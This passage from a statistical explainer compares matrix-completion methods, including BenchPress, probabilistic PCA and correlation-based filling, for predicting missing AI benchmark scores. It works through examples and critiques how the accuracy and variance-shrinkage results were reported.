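Hard-Impute and Soft-Impute give different estimates for a table whose first row is 2 and 1 and whose second row is 4 and an empty cell. If the table has rank 1, its rows are proportional and the missing value must be 2. Hard-Impute with R = 1 starts at 0, moves to 0.41, 0.74 and 0.99 in its first three rounds, then slowly approaches 2. Soft-Impute with λ = 1 settles at about 0.83. It also gets the measured cells wrong, estimating the 4 as 3.1, because the penalty pulls every estimate towards zero. A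 λ of 1 is very large for such a small table. Mazumder and colleagues suggest an optional last step that keeps the layers but re-estimates their strengths without the penalty.

### An early use with hardly any gaps

In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) used the same kind of repeated filling two years before BenchPress. They wanted to predict how well models would do on complex tasks from a few underlying capabilities, which they extracted by PCA from the scores of 77 open models on eight standard benchmarks. They started each missing score at the benchmark's average, then replaced it with the value implied by the first principal component, repeating the replacement up to 1,000 times.

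Ruan and colleagues were missing less than 1% of their scores, at most six cells out of 616, and they say failed evaluation runs may have caused these gaps. They took scores from standardised leaderboards where they could and ran the other tests themselves. Their finding that a few components describe most of the variation therefore hardly depends on imputation, so it is poor evidence that imputation works on a table in which three-quarters of the cells are empty.

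### The BenchPress algorithm

BenchPress has to deal with much larger gaps, and with benchmarks on different scales. Zeng and Papailiopoulos chose its method after comparing twelve ways of predicting scores, each with seven ways of transforming them. It has five steps:

1. Convert percentage scores to logits, and leave other scores, such as contest ratings, on their own scale.
2. Standardise each benchmark, by subtracting the average of its measured values and dividing by their standard deviation.
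3. From the measured cells, compute the overall average g, each model's average a_m and each benchmark's average c_b.
4. Fit a rank-2 correction to what these averages leave unexplained.
5. Undo the standardisation and the logit, and cut off any percentage below 0 or above 100.

The prediction on the standardised scale is

x̂_mb = g + (a_m − g) + (c_b − g) + u_m·v_b

where u_m and v_b each hold two numbers, and the dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding. BenchPress chooses these numbers to minimise

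Σ over measured cells [x_mb − g − (a_m − g) − (c_b − g) − u_m·v_b]² + λ × (Σ ‖u_m‖² + Σ ‖v_b‖²), with λ = 0.1

The double bars mean the square root of the sum of squares, so the second part penalises large factors. R is 2 because two factors gave the lowest error on hidden scores. After step 2, every benchmark has an average of zero, so g and c_b are also zero and the prediction simplifies to the model's own average plus the correction.

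The fitting method is alternating least squares. With the benchmarks' numbers held fixed, finding each model's numbers is an ordinary regression with a small penalty:

u_m = (V_mᵀV_m + λI)⁻¹ V_mᵀ r_m

Here V_m holds the factors of the benchmarks on which model m has scores, r_m holds the part of those scores that the averages don't explain, and I is the identity matrix. The algorithm does this for every model, then holds the models' factors fixed and does the same for every benchmark, repeating both steps until the factors converge. The fit ignores empty cells. Because the problem isn't convex in U and V together, BenchPress runs the algorithm from ten random starting points and averages the ten completed tables.

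The penalty shrinks u most for models with few scores. If there is a single factor, every benchmark has v = 1, and a model's unexplained scores are all 0.4, then without a penalty u would be 0.4 however many scores the model had. With λ = 0.1, u is 0.4/1.1 = 0.36 for a model with one score and 1.2/3.1 = 0.39 for a model with three.

Hastie and colleagues show that, if R is large enough, penalising the squares of the factors gives the same completed table as Soft-Impute's penalty on the sum of the singular values. In BenchPress, the limit of two factors probably does more than the penalty to keep the rank low, since a penalty of 0.1 is light.

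### BenchPress on the six-model table

A hand calculation on the six-model table shows that the recipe's column averages can understate how much harder one benchmark is than another. The old benchmark's measured logits average 0.5 and the new one's average −0.5, a difference of 1, although the true difference in difficulty is 3. The difference in averages is too small because the stronger models took the harder test. Standardising then gives both columns the same four values: −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34.

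Model 5 has one score, 0.45 standard deviations above the new benchmark's average. Its offset therefore puts it 0.45 standard deviations above the old benchmark's average too, which is a logit of 1, or 73.1%. The true value is 95.3%, and even model 4, a weaker model, scored 88.1%. The rank-2 correction can't fix this because model 5's only score equals its own average. That leaves no residual to fit, so the penalty sets the model's two factors to zero. The other three filled cells are also wrong by 2 logits. Model 6 gets 88.1% instead of 98.2%, and models 1 and 2 get 11.9% and 26.9% on the new benchmark instead of 1.8% and 4.7%.

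The example is more extreme than the real data, where every model has at least 15 scores. Many models have results on both older and newer tests, and the correction can use these results to adjust for some benchmarks' averages coming from stronger models than others. But the same error could affect a model whose scores all come from one period, however many it has. Fitting the capabilities and difficulties together by least squares, instead of taking plain averages first, would avoid the problem and give the right values in all four cells of the example.

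### Probabilistic matrix factorisation

Soft-Impute and alternating least squares fill each empty cell with a single number. Probabilistic versions model how the scores arose and can also estimate how uncertain each filled-in number is. Below, N(a, s) is a normal distribution with mean a and variance s, and all scores are transformed and standardised.

Probabilistic matrix factorisation, which Mnih and Salakhutdinov published in 2008, assumes that each measured score is the product of the factors plus noise. The likelihood, meaning the probability of the measured scores given the factors, is

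Π over measured cells N(x_mb; u_m·v_b, σ²)

The method also gives every factor a prior distribution, N(0, τ²), so large factors are improbable before anyone looks at the data. The most probable factors are then those that minimise

Σ over measured cells (x_mb − u_m·v_b)² + (σ²/τ²) × (Σ ‖u_m‖² + Σ ‖v_b‖²)

This is the BenchPress objective without the offsets, with λ = σ²/τ², so the penalty is equivalent to the prior. A λ of 0.1 corresponds to a noise variance one tenth of the variance expected in the factors.

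Finding only the most probable factors gives no measure of uncertainty, and that is how Zeng and Papailiopoulos use the method in their comparison. If the benchmarks' factors are known, however, the model's factors have a normal distribution given its scores x_m:

mean: û_m = (V_mᵀV_m + λI)⁻¹ V_mᵀ x_m

variance: S_m = σ² (V_mᵀV_m + λI)⁻¹

The mean of the model's factors, û_m, comes from the same regression as in alternating least squares. An empty cell then has mean v_b·û_m and variance v_bᵀS_m v_b + σ². The first term of the variance comes from uncertainty about the model's factors and shrinks as the model gets more scores. The second term is noise in the missing score itself, which other scores can't remove. The formula leaves out uncertainty about the benchmark's factors, so it understates the variance when few models have taken the benchmark.

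### Probabilistic PCA

Probabilistic PCA treats the two sides of the table differently. The benchmarks have fixed but unknown averages μ and factor loadings W, which say how strongly each benchmark responds to each factor. The models are random draws from a population, each with a vector of factors z_m from N(0, I):

x_m = μ + W z_m + noise, with noise variance σ²

Averaging over all the values z_m could take gives a likelihood that doesn't contain the models' factors at all:

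Π over models N(x_m,obs; μ_obs, W_obs W_obsᵀ + σ²I)

The label "obs" means that the formula uses only the benchmarks that have a score for that model. The formula treats an incomplete row as a shorter one, so the gaps don't need to be filled before fitting.

Analysts usually fit it by expectation-maximisation (EM), which alternates between two steps. The expectation step takes the current μ, W and σ² and works out the distribution of each model's factors:

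mean: ẑ_m = (W_obsᵀW_obs + σ²I)⁻¹ W_obsᵀ (x_m,obs − μ_obs)

variance: S_m = σ² (W_obsᵀW_obs + σ²I)⁻¹

The maximisation step re-estimates each benchmark's average μ_b and loadings w_b (its row of W) by regressing its measured scores on the models' estimated factors ẑ_m. Because the factors are uncertain, the step adds their variances S_m to the sums of squares in that regression. It then updates σ². The likelihood never falls between rounds. After the last round, the predicted score for an empty cell has mean μ_b + w_b·ẑ_m and variance w_bᵀS_m w_b + σ².

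Because the fit estimates μ and W together, μ_b doesn't have to equal the plain average of the measured scores on benchmark b. If the models with a score on b look strong on other tests, the estimate of μ_b falls below that average to allow for it. The offsets in BenchPress lack this adjustment.

### Filling from correlations

Smola (2026), in *Submodular Benchmark Selection*, drops the factors and works with the correlations between benchmarks. His aim is to choose a few benchmarks to run on a new model and predict the others. He treats a model's standardised scores as a draw from a multivariate normal distribution with mean zero and correlation matrix C. The likelihood of the measured scores is

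Π over models N(x_m,obs; 0, C_obs,obs)

If C is known, the missing scores of a model have a normal distribution too, given the ones it has:

mean: C_mis,obs (C_obs,obs)⁻¹ x_m,obs

variance: C_mis,mis − C_mis,obs (C_obs,obs)⁻¹ C_obs,mis

The mean is a linear regression of the missing benchmarks on the measured ones, with coefficients from the correlations. For his predictions, Smola adds 0.01 to the diagonal of C_obs,obs, which stops two nearly identical benchmarks from producing huge coefficients of opposite sign. He also notes that the formula is the best linear predictor for any distribution with these correlations, so it still applies even though tests show that most of the scores don't follow a bell curve.

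The hard part is estimating C. If at least 90% of the cells are filled and there are at least as many models as benchmarks, Smola computes each correlation from the models that have scores on both benchmarks. On emptier tables he uses expectation-maximisation (EM). The expectation step fills each gap with its conditional mean. The maximisation step recomputes the averages and covariances from the filled table, then adds the conditional variance of the filled cells to the covariances. Without this addition, the scores would look less variable and the benchmarks more closely correlated than they are, because the filled values lie exactly on the regression line.

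A full correlation matrix is much more flexible than a few factors, but it has far more entries to estimate. The filtered BenchPress matrix has 2,604 measured scores on 133 benchmarks. Estimating every pairwise correlation means fitting 8,778 values, compared with 434 factor values at rank 2. Smola used an earlier BenchPress table of 83 models and 49 benchmarks, which had roughly 1,400 scores for 1,176 correlations. He concluded that too few models had scores on both benchmarks in a pair to estimate the correlations well. Probabilistic PCA is a compromise because it also implies a correlation between every pair of benchmarks, but derives them all from the few columns of W.

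### A worked case with one factor

Suppose there is one factor with variance 1, every benchmark has a loading of 0.9 on it, and the noise has variance 0.19. Each benchmark then has a variance of 0.9² + 0.19 = 1, and any two benchmarks have a correlation of 0.81. A new model scores 2 standard deviations above average on one benchmark. Its estimated factor is

ẑ = 0.9 × 2 / (0.81 + 0.19) = 1.8

and its predicted score on an unseen benchmark is 0.9 × 1.8 = 1.62. The formula with correlations gives the same answer directly, as 0.81 × 2.

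If the model scores 2 on three benchmarks, the estimate of the factor rises:

ẑ = 0.9 × (2 + 2 + 2) / (3 × 0.81 + 0.19) = 5.4 / 2.62 = 2.06

The prediction is now about 1.85, and with more scores of 2 it would approach 2. The method gives less weight to a single high score than to three because a single score is more likely to be partly luck.

The variance of the prediction is 0.81 × 0.19 + 0.19 = 0.34 with one score and 0.81 × 0.0725 + 0.19 = 0.25 with three. The standard deviation therefore falls only from 0.59 to 0.50, and it cannot fall below 0.44, the square root of the noise variance. If the unseen benchmark has an average of 50% and a standard deviation of 15 points, the prediction is 74% give or take 9 points with one score, and 78% give or take 7.5 points with three.

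When scores are predicted on the logit scale, converting the mean logit back to a percentage generally doesn't give the mean percentage. If a missing score has a mean logit of 3 and a standard deviation of 1, the mean logit converts to 95.3%, but the average of the possible percentages is about 93%, because scores can fall much further below 95% than they can rise above it. The converted value is the median of the possible scores, so an analyst who wants the average has to compute it from the whole distribution.

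### A network trained on synthetic tables

*Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model* (Saha, Feitelberg and colleagues, 2026) uses a neural network instead of a formula. The researchers trained the network, MatrixFormer, on more than a million artificial tables, most with between 5% and 75% of the cells hidden. For each empty cell in a new table, the network produces a probability distribution over 5,000 possible values and fills the cell with the mean, without further training. The researchers have applied it to film ratings, economic data and AI benchmark scores.

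MatrixFormer still depends on assumptions, which now lie in the choice of artificial tables used to train it. Some of these tables have low rank, and in others the strength of the layers declines slowly. In some, the chance of a gap depends on the hidden value, so the training includes data that are missing not at random. This doesn't establish whether MatrixFormer can handle the particular way AI developers withhold scores. Saha and colleagues also leave for future work a check on whether the predicted distributions have the right width.

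### What the methods assume about the gaps

The formulas for probabilistic PCA and for filling from correlations don't account for why scores are missing, which is valid only if they are missing at random. Smola calls that unlikely for benchmark tables, because a model's age, developer and popularity affect which tests people run on it. Many of these gaps would be ignorable if the analysis included release dates, but none of the formulas above does, so they are safe only to the extent that a model's measured scores carry the same information as its date. The scores probably carry much of it for a recent model tested on several hard benchmarks, but may not for a model with three scores on specialised tests.

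### Recovery guarantees

From 2008 onwards, Emmanuel Candès, Benjamin Recht, Terence Tao and others proved that filling a low-rank table can recover the missing cells exactly under certain conditions. If enough cells of an n-by-n matrix of rank r are known without noise, then with high probability the true matrix is the only one with the smallest nuclear norm among all matrices that match those cells. The number of cells needed is roughly n × r multiplied by a power of the logarithm of n, which is a tiny share of the cells in a large low-rank matrix.

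The theorems also require two other conditions. The first is incoherence, which means that the matrix's information is spread over many rows and columns. A table of zeros with a single 1 has rank 1, but nobody could guess the 1 without seeing that cell. Similarly, if only one benchmark tests some ability, you can't tell from the other benchmarks which models have it. The second condition is that the revealed cells are a uniform random sample.

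The required number of cells is too vague to be useful for tables as small as those in AI evaluation. With n = 133 and r = 2, n × r × log n is about 1,300, but n × r × (log n)² is about 6,400. The filtered BenchPress matrix has 2,604 scores, which is between the two. The theorems also multiply these figures by constants that depend on the unknown matrix. *Predictive Low Rank Matrix Learning under Partial Observations* (2024) describes such conditions as "strong and hard to verify in practice". Uniform sampling is easier to check, and Zeng and Papailiopoulos say that the scores in their table are not sampled uniformly.

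The methods can still work without the guarantee. The gaps in the six-model table are far from random, yet the two models with scores on both benchmarks are enough to recover every missing value. But the methods do need a link between the benchmarks. If evaluators had never run the new benchmark on models 3 and 4, the old benchmark would cover only models 1 to 4 and the new one only models 5 and 6. An analyst could then make the new benchmark as hard or as easy as they liked, adjust the capabilities of models 5 and 6 to match, and still fit every measured score perfectly. One shared model is enough to determine the difference in difficulty. If the benchmarks can also have different slopes, it takes two, and each extra factor requires at least one more.

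When few models have scores on both benchmarks, noise can make the filled cells unreliable. Suppose each measured logit in the six-model table has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.3. The estimated difference between the benchmarks, averaged over models 3 and 4, then also has a standard error of 0.3, and any error in it carries into all four filled cells. If the estimate is 3.3 instead of 3, models 5 and 6 are 0.3 too high on the old benchmark, and models 1 and 2 are 0.3 too low on the new one. Averaging the filled cells on either benchmark doesn't cancel this error, and adding more models with only one of the two scores wouldn't reduce it.

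## How accurately hidden scores are recovered

Nobody knows the true values of the empty cells, so researchers test these methods by hiding some of the measured scores and predicting them from the others. They then compare the predictions for these hidden scores, called held-out cells, with the published values.

### The main BenchPress test

Zeng and Papailiopoulos tested BenchPress on their filtered matrix of 84 models and 133 benchmarks. For each model, they hid some of its scores at random, fitted the method to all the remaining scores in the table, and predicted the hidden ones. They used ten random seeds with three splits, or folds, per seed, which gave about 20,000 predictions per method. They report hiding half of each model's scores, though three ordinary folds would hide a third at a time.

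Their main measure is the median absolute error, which they chose because a few large misses would dominate an average. If a method misses five scores by 1, 2, 4, 9 and 30 points, its median absolute error is 4 points, and it would still be 4 if the worst miss were 60.

BenchPress had a median absolute error of 4.63 points, so about half its predictions were within 4.6 points of the published score. Other methods did as follows:

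| Method | Median absolute error, points |
|---|---|
| The benchmark's average, on the logit scale | 10.04 |
| Capability components of Ruan and colleagues, from the eight best-covered benchmarks | 5.94 |
| Repeated filling with a rank-2 SVD, on the logit scale | 5.10 |
| GPT-5.5, with model and benchmark names hidden | 4.70 |
| Regression on correlated benchmarks, for the 84% of cells it can predict | 4.64 |
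| BenchPress | 4.63 |
| GPT-5.5, with names visible | 3.50 |

BenchPress has roughly half the error of using each benchmark's average as the guess, but it is only slightly more accurate than the next-best methods. The regression methods do about as well on the cells they fill, but they leave about a seventh to two-fifths of the cells blank, depending on their settings, because too few models or benchmarks overlap. The blank cells are probably harder to predict than average, so the comparison favors regression. BenchPress predicts every cell, which is the main reason to prefer it.

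The result is unlikely to come from trying many methods and picking a lucky one. Zeng and Papailiopoulos also ranked the methods on a separate set of validation cells, and the BenchPress settings came first among the 203 configurations that fill every cell. The logit transform lowered the error on those validation cells too, to 5.20 points from 5.95 for the same method on raw percentages.

Some of the 4.6-point error is noise that no method could remove. Repeated runs give slightly different scores, and Zeng and Papailiopoulos note that changing the harness can move a score by more than 5 points. The error also depends on which cells are in the test. It was 4.92 points without the minimum-score filter and 3.83 with the strictest workable one, partly because strict filters discard the sparse rows and columns that are hardest to predict.

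### A language model as the predictor

For each hidden score, Zeng and Papailiopoulos asked GPT-5.5 for a quick estimate, giving it the target model's known scores and those of the five models whose scores correlated best with them. Its error was 4.70 points, almost the same as BenchPress's, when neutral labels such as "Benchmark A" replaced the names, and 3.50 points when the real names were shown.

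This doesn't necessarily make GPT-5.5 the better predictor. Many of the hidden scores had been public for months or years, so it may have seen them in training. Model and benchmark names also carry legitimate information that BenchPress doesn't use, such as that a model is small or that a benchmark tests coding. The experiment can't show whether GPT-5.5 recalled the scores or inferred them. A test on scores published after its training ended would better distinguish the two.

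### Three other tables

Zeng and Papailiopoulos repeated the test on the August 2026 update of their own table and on two tables they rebuilt from other collections. The table from HELM, a leaderboard that runs many models on a common set of tests, has 83 models and 207 benchmarks, with 57% of its cells filled. The table from Every Eval Ever has 653 models and 498 benchmarks, with under 8% of its cells filled.

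Errors in points aren't comparable between tables, because scores vary more in some than in others. BenchPress's error on HELM was 2.87 points, compared with 4.63 on the original table, but its typical HELM prediction was off by a larger share of the true score (10.7%, compared with 7.8%). Guessing each benchmark's median gives an error of 4.12 points on HELM, and BenchPress reduces that by only 30%. On Every Eval Ever, BenchPress's error was 2.89 points, which is 59% lower than the 7.00 points from guessing the median.

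The August update is larger but has a smaller share of its cells filled. The error on it was 4.43 points, the lowest of the 329 configurations tested. Lower overall coverage therefore doesn't necessarily make predictions worse, provided each model and benchmark still has a minimum number of scores.

### Predicting models released later

The main test is easier than predicting a new model's scores, because the table can include models released after the one whose scores are hidden. Zeng and Papailiopoulos therefore ran a stricter test on 27 models, from DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) to GPT-5.1 (November 2025). For each one, they fitted BenchPress only to models released before it (between 23 and 59 models). They then revealed one, five or ten of the new model's scores at random and predicted the rest.

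The median error across the 27 models was 9.20 points after one revealed score, 4.83 after five and 2.57 after ten. The error after one score is only slightly lower than the error from using a benchmark's average in the main test. This isn't surprising, since one can't tell from a single result whether a model is strong in general or only on that task.

However, the figure of 2.57 understates the error on hidden scores, because the calculation also includes the revealed scores, each with an error of zero. The median model in this test has 34 scores. After ten are revealed, the calculation takes the median of ten zeros and 24 real errors, which falls between the seventh and eighth smallest real errors. The median of the real errors alone would fall between the twelfth and thirteenth. Grok 3 Beta has only 21 scores, so its reported error of 0.5 points is roughly the smallest of its 11 real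 errors in a typical run.

The extra zeros matter least for models with many scores. Three of the 27 models have more than 60 scores, and with ten revealed, their errors were 4.2 points (GPT-5), 4.2 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) and 5.7 (Claude Sonnet 4.5). A fairer estimate of the error with ten revealed scores is probably about 4 to 6 points. The zeros affect the figure for five scores less, and the figure for one score hardly at all.

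Zeng and Papailiopoulos also left out hidden scores for which BenchPress could not produce a prediction. This presumably affected benchmarks that no earlier model had taken, which may be the ones a buyer comparing new models cares about.

### Choosing five benchmarks to run

To find which few benchmarks are most useful to run on a new model, Zeng and Papailiopoulos built up a set by repeatedly adding the benchmark that most reduced the error over the whole table. The best five were GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions), Humanity's Last Exam, the Codeforces programming rating, MMLU-Pro and the puzzle test ARC-AGI-1. With only these five scores visible for a model, the median error was 3.93 points. With five cheaper benchmarks, it was 4.55. Both sets did clearly better than random choices.

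The researchers selected the probes on the same table that they used to measure the error, so the error for a new model would probably be larger. They acknowledge that the figures don't show how well a fixed set of five would work on other data. They also count the probe scores as errors of zero, which lowers the reported median. Five benchmarks hold at most 420 of the 2,604 scores, so that median could be as low as the 40th percentile of the errors on the remaining scores. Counting zeros also favours popular benchmarks as probes, because a benchmark that nearly every model has taken adds more zeros than one that few have taken.

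Exactly which benchmarks make up a good set seems to matter less. Zeng and Papailiopoulos tried all 53,130 sets of five from 25 cheap benchmarks. The best set lowered the error only from 4.55 to 4.47 points, and it shared three benchmarks with the set they had built step by step.

### Putting models in order

Someone choosing between two models may only need to know which one would score higher. Zeng and Papailiopoulos took pairs of models with published scores on the same benchmark, hid at least one of the two scores, and checked whether the completed table ranked the two models correctly. It did for 83.8% of pairs, compared with 50% expected from guessing, and for 92.1% of pairs whose true scores differed by at least 5 points.

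About 77% of the pairs were at least 5 points apart because the table covers a wide range of models, from Llama 3.2 1B, which is small enough for a phone, to GPT-5.5. Models that different are easy to rank, but buyers usually choose between models with similar scores. The reported accuracies are medians across benchmarks. If they were simple averages over pairs, the order would be right for only about 56% of the pairs less than 5 points apart.

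BenchPress is also less reliable at identifying the top models. On the typical benchmark, its predicted top 10% contained 72.4% of the models that belonged there, and its predicted top 30% contained 83.9%.

### Which scores are hard to predict

Zeng and Papailiopoulos tested 16 possible causes of error, seven related to the benchmark and nine to the model. They tested some by looking for a correlation with the error, and others by removing part of the data and checking whether predictions got worse.

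Predictions were clearly worse for a benchmark if models' scores on it were widely spread, if few models had taken it, or if no other benchmark correlated strongly with it. In a controlled test on 23 well-covered benchmarks, the error on ten hidden scores was 5.83 points when five other models' scores on the benchmark were visible, 4.96 with ten visible, and 4.69 with twenty. Most of the improvement therefore came from going from five visible scores to ten.

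Predictions were more accurate for models with many scores and for those that closely matched another model in the table. Reasoning models and high-scoring models were also easier to predict. Older training data made predictions worse. When the newest third of the models was predicted from three revealed scores each, training on the middle third gave more accurate results than training on the oldest third. Errors were about forty times as large for the hardest models as for the easiest.

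Removing all benchmarks on the same subject made no detectable difference, so BenchPress can apparently predict a mathematics score without other mathematics tests. The effect of removing models from the same developer is less clear. The p-value was 0.011 for percentage errors, just above the researchers' significance threshold of 0.01, and 0.094 for errors in points. In his own study, Smola held out whole families of related models and usually found them harder to predict.

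Correlations based on few shared models can make close matches between benchmarks look more common than they are. Zeng and Papailiopoulos found that 127 of 132 benchmarks had a correlation of at least 0.85, positive or negative, with some other benchmark, but they accepted correlations based on as few as five shared models. If 100 unrelated benchmarks each shared five models with a target, about seven would reach 0.85 by chance. As a warning, the researchers cite a correlation of 0.99, based on five frontier models, between GDPval, which tests professional work, and WideSearch, which tests web search.

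### Telling good predictions from bad ones

A user can't measure the error in a predicted score when the true score is missing, but may be able to estimate it. Zeng and Papailiopoulos trained a small neural network to estimate this error from how much different prediction methods disagree about a cell and how much related data the table holds. They trained it on some held-out cells and tested it on others.

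BenchPress's median error was 1.83 points on the 20% of cells that the network rated safest, 2.51 on the safest 40% and 3.10 on the safest 60%. The network can therefore pick out scores that an evaluator might not need to measure. Some of these are probably on benchmarks where all models score alike, and there the benchmark's average might predict scores nearly as well. Comparing BenchPress with that average on the same cells would show how much BenchPress adds.

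The same estimates give 90% prediction intervals about 27 points wide, so a predicted score of 60% would typically come with a range from about 46% to 74%. If all errors followed a single bell curve with a median absolute error of 4.6 points, the interval would need to extend only 11 points either side instead of 13.5, so large errors are more common than that curve would predict. The range may be acceptable for a rough idea of a model's level, but it is too wide to separate most leading models.

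### Results with squared errors

Smola got far worse results on an earlier BenchPress table, using a measure that gives large misses much more weight. He held out a tenth of the models at a time, predicted each model's hidden scores from a few selected benchmarks, and repeated this over 50 splits. The measure, R², is the share of the variance in the hidden scores that the predictions explain. It is 1 when the predictions are perfect and 0 when they are no better than guessing each benchmark's average.

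He chose the benchmarks in several ways and recommends facility location, a method he takes from *Coresets Before Score Sets* (Yao, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026). It looks for a set in which every benchmark has a strong positive correlation with at least one member. With five benchmarks chosen this way, he found:

| Table | Models | Benchmarks | Cells filled | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU subjects | 5,452 | 57 | 100% | 0.92 |
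| MTEB, tests of text-embedding models | 263 | 56 | 77% | 0.77 |
| Nine leaderboards merged | 118 | 114 | 31% | 0.61 |
| Earlier BenchPress table | 83 | 49 | 34% | 0.05 |

An R² of 0.92 leaves a typical (root-mean-square) error of 0.28 standard deviations, while an R² of 0.05 leaves 0.97. On the BenchPress table, no method of choosing benchmarks was significantly better than picking them at random.

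Smola's calculations did not predict this failure. One of his selection methods, explained variance, also predicts the R² it should reach if the correlations estimated from the data are right. On MMLU, the predicted R² was 0.921 and the actual R² was 0.920. On the BenchPress table, the predicted R² was 0.756 and the actual R² was −0.085, which is worse than guessing the averages. A predicted R² can be badly wrong when the table is too sparse to estimate correlations.

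These results don't contradict the median error of 4.6 points. In the example with misses of 1, 2, 4, 9 and 30 points, the miss of 30 doesn't affect the median but accounts for 90% of the squared error. Smola's predictor also uses at most five scores per held-out model, and often fewer, because many models lack some of the chosen scores. It has to estimate a full set of correlations, whereas BenchPress estimates two factors. Zeng and Papailiopoulos report medians, so we can't tell how much each difference contributes. For anyone who plans to average or regress the filled scores, R² matters more than the median, because large misses carry through into those calculations.

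More flexible methods have had mixed results. In October 2026, Saha and colleagues reported testing MatrixFormer, their network trained on artificial tables, on the same four tables. With 15 chosen benchmarks, it had a higher R² than kernel ridge, a regression method that can fit curves, on the merged leaderboards and the BenchPress table, but a lower one on the fuller MMLU and MTEB tables. Prior training may help most when a table has little data to learn from, though four tables are not much evidence. Smola tried TabImpute, an earlier network by some of the same researchers, and found it far worse than his simple linear predictor. He also found no significant gain from low-rank completion.

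### Scores that nobody measured

In all these tests, researchers can only hide scores that somebody has already published. The scores missing from the table differ from the published ones and are probably harder to predict.

In the BenchPress table, at least 23 of the 133 benchmarks have 30 or more scores. Those 23 account for at least 26% of the measured scores that the test draws from, but no more than 15% of the empty cells. Well-covered benchmarks, which are easier to predict, therefore make up a larger share of the test than of the scores BenchPress has to fill in. The median error on the empty cells is likely to be above 4.6 points, but the table alone doesn't show by how much.

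The staircase pattern makes this worse. In the six-model example, only models 3 and 4 have scores on both benchmarks, so an analyst can hide one score and predict it from the other only for those two. Even perfect predictions for them wouldn't confirm that models 5 and 6 would score 95.3% and 98.2% on the old benchmark. The strict test on 27 later models does check how well older models' scores predict newer models' scores, but it too uses only scores that developers or other evaluators chose to publish.

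A method can predict published scores well but overestimate the ones a developer withheld, as the example of model 4 showed. In the test on 23 benchmarks, the 80% prediction intervals contained the true score almost exactly 80% of the time, but they would be as reliable for unpublished scores only if the prediction errors were similar to those for published scores.

Smola says that on sparse tables his test measures prediction from scores a leaderboard already has, whereas in real use an evaluator would run every chosen benchmark on the new model. A fairer test needs scores that were collected without regard to how well the models were likely to do. Yao and colleagues collected roughly this kind of data by running 18 models on more than 61,000 prompts from 35 benchmarks. Only 4.3% of the results are missing, mainly because some models had become unavailable. They used the results to tune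 and test a way of choosing prompts by their text. Someone could also use them to test BenchPress, by hiding the scores that developers never published and measuring how well it recovers them. Since all 18 are frontier models, predictions for old models on new benchmarks would still need a separate test.

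## How imputation shrinks variance and how analysts restore it

Filled-in scores vary less than the real scores would, because a best guess leaves out the part of a missing score that the measured scores can't predict. An analysis of the whole filled table can therefore be misleading even when the method predicts hidden scores well.

The crudest way to fill a gap is to use the benchmark's average. In the six-model example, the true logits on the old benchmark run from −1 to 4 and have a variance of 2.92. The four measured logits average 0.5. If an analyst puts 0.5 in both gaps, the column's variance is only 0.83.

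Filling causes only part of this drop. The four measured logits have a variance of 1.25, because the two strongest models never took the test. Filling the two gaps with the average cuts that variance by a third, because the filled values add no spread. Adding random variation to the filled cells could bring it back to about 1.25. To get back to 2.92, the analyst has to predict the missing scores better, for example by using models 3 and 4 to link the two benchmarks.

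### The variance of best guesses

The guess with the smallest expected squared error is the conditional mean, which is the average value of the missing score across models with the same measured scores. Call the missing score X, its conditional mean M and the difference between them E, so that X = M + E. For any given set of measured scores, E averages zero, because otherwise M would not be the mean. E is therefore uncorrelated with M, and the variances add up:

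variance of X = variance of M + variance of E

The variance of E is the conditional variance of the missing score, averaged over models. Rearranging gives

variance of best guesses = total variance − average conditional variance

In the earlier one-factor example, every benchmark has a variance of 1, and a missing score has a conditional variance of 0.34 given one measured score. The predictions therefore have a variance of only 0.66 across models. With three measured scores, their variance rises to 0.75, but because of noise it can't exceed 0.81 however many scores are measured.

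The effect on a whole column depends on the share of its cells that hold measured scores. If that share were 23.3%, as in the filtered BenchPress matrix, and an analyst filled each remaining cell from one score, the column's variance would be about 0.74.

BenchPress puts a single prediction in each of its 8,568 empty cells. These predictions only approximate conditional means, because Zeng and Papailiopoulos start from each model's plain average without shrinking it. This makes little difference even with 15 scores per model, the minimum in their matrix. In the one-factor example, the variance would be 0.82 for plain averages and 0.80 for conditional means, about a fifth too low in both cases.

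Economists have the same problem when they estimate how much each school raises its pupils' test scores. In *Shrink Responsibly*, Hull and Kolesár (2026) use data on 86 elementary schools in North Carolina. The raw estimates have a standard deviation of 0.121, which is too large because it includes estimation noise. The best guesses of each school's effect have a standard deviation of 0.097, which is too small. To estimate the true spread, they subtract the average squared standard error from the variance of the raw estimates, which gives a standard deviation of 0.109. An analyst who only wants to know how much AI models differ in capability could do the same without filling any cells.

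### Models with few scores

Shrinkage also affects the estimated capability of individual models, even if nobody fills the table. Suppose a model has k measured scores, each equal to w times its factor z plus noise with variance σ². The estimated factor is w times the sum of the scores, divided by kw² + σ². On average the sum of the scores is kwz, so the average estimate is

z × kw² / (kw² + σ²)

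The fraction is the shrinkage multiplier. With w = 0.7 and σ² = 0.51, it is 0.49 for a model with one score, 0.66 with two, 0.83 with five and 0.95 with twenty. If two models both have a true factor of 2, the estimate will average about 1.3 for the one with two scores and about 1.9 for the one with twenty. The model with more scores will usually rank higher, although the two are equally capable.

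This problem is separate from the lost spread in the filled cells. More scores per model would nearly remove the pull on the factor, but the filled cells would still lack the noise variance of 0.51.

Shrinkage nevertheless reduces the average error over all models. If the statistical model is right, the true factor averages 1.3 among models with an estimate of 1.3. But shrinkage makes the estimates for exceptional models less accurate. Hull and Kolesár give a formula for how far from average a unit must be before shrinkage increases its expected squared error. For a model with two scores in this example, the limit is about 1.6 standard deviations, and a model that sets records may well be beyond it. Hull and Kolesár advise using the unshrunk estimate when only one particular unit matters.

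Simple shrinkage also assumes that poorly measured units are otherwise typical. That was false for the middle schools in Hull and Kolesár's data, where the schools with the noisiest estimates tended to be the worst. When Hull and Kolesár allowed for this, their estimate of the standard deviation of school quality fell from 0.143 to between 0.090 and 0.095.

It is probably false for AI models too. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) estimated the capability of 782 models from 4,605 benchmark scores. The median standard error was 0.187 for the least capable fifth of models and 0.084 for the most capable fifth, mainly because developers and leaderboards test strong models on more benchmarks. Pulling the estimate for a weak, rarely tested model toward the average of all models will therefore tend to overrate it. Analysts can reduce this problem by using the average of similar models instead,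 such as those released at about the same time.

### Guesses treated as measurements

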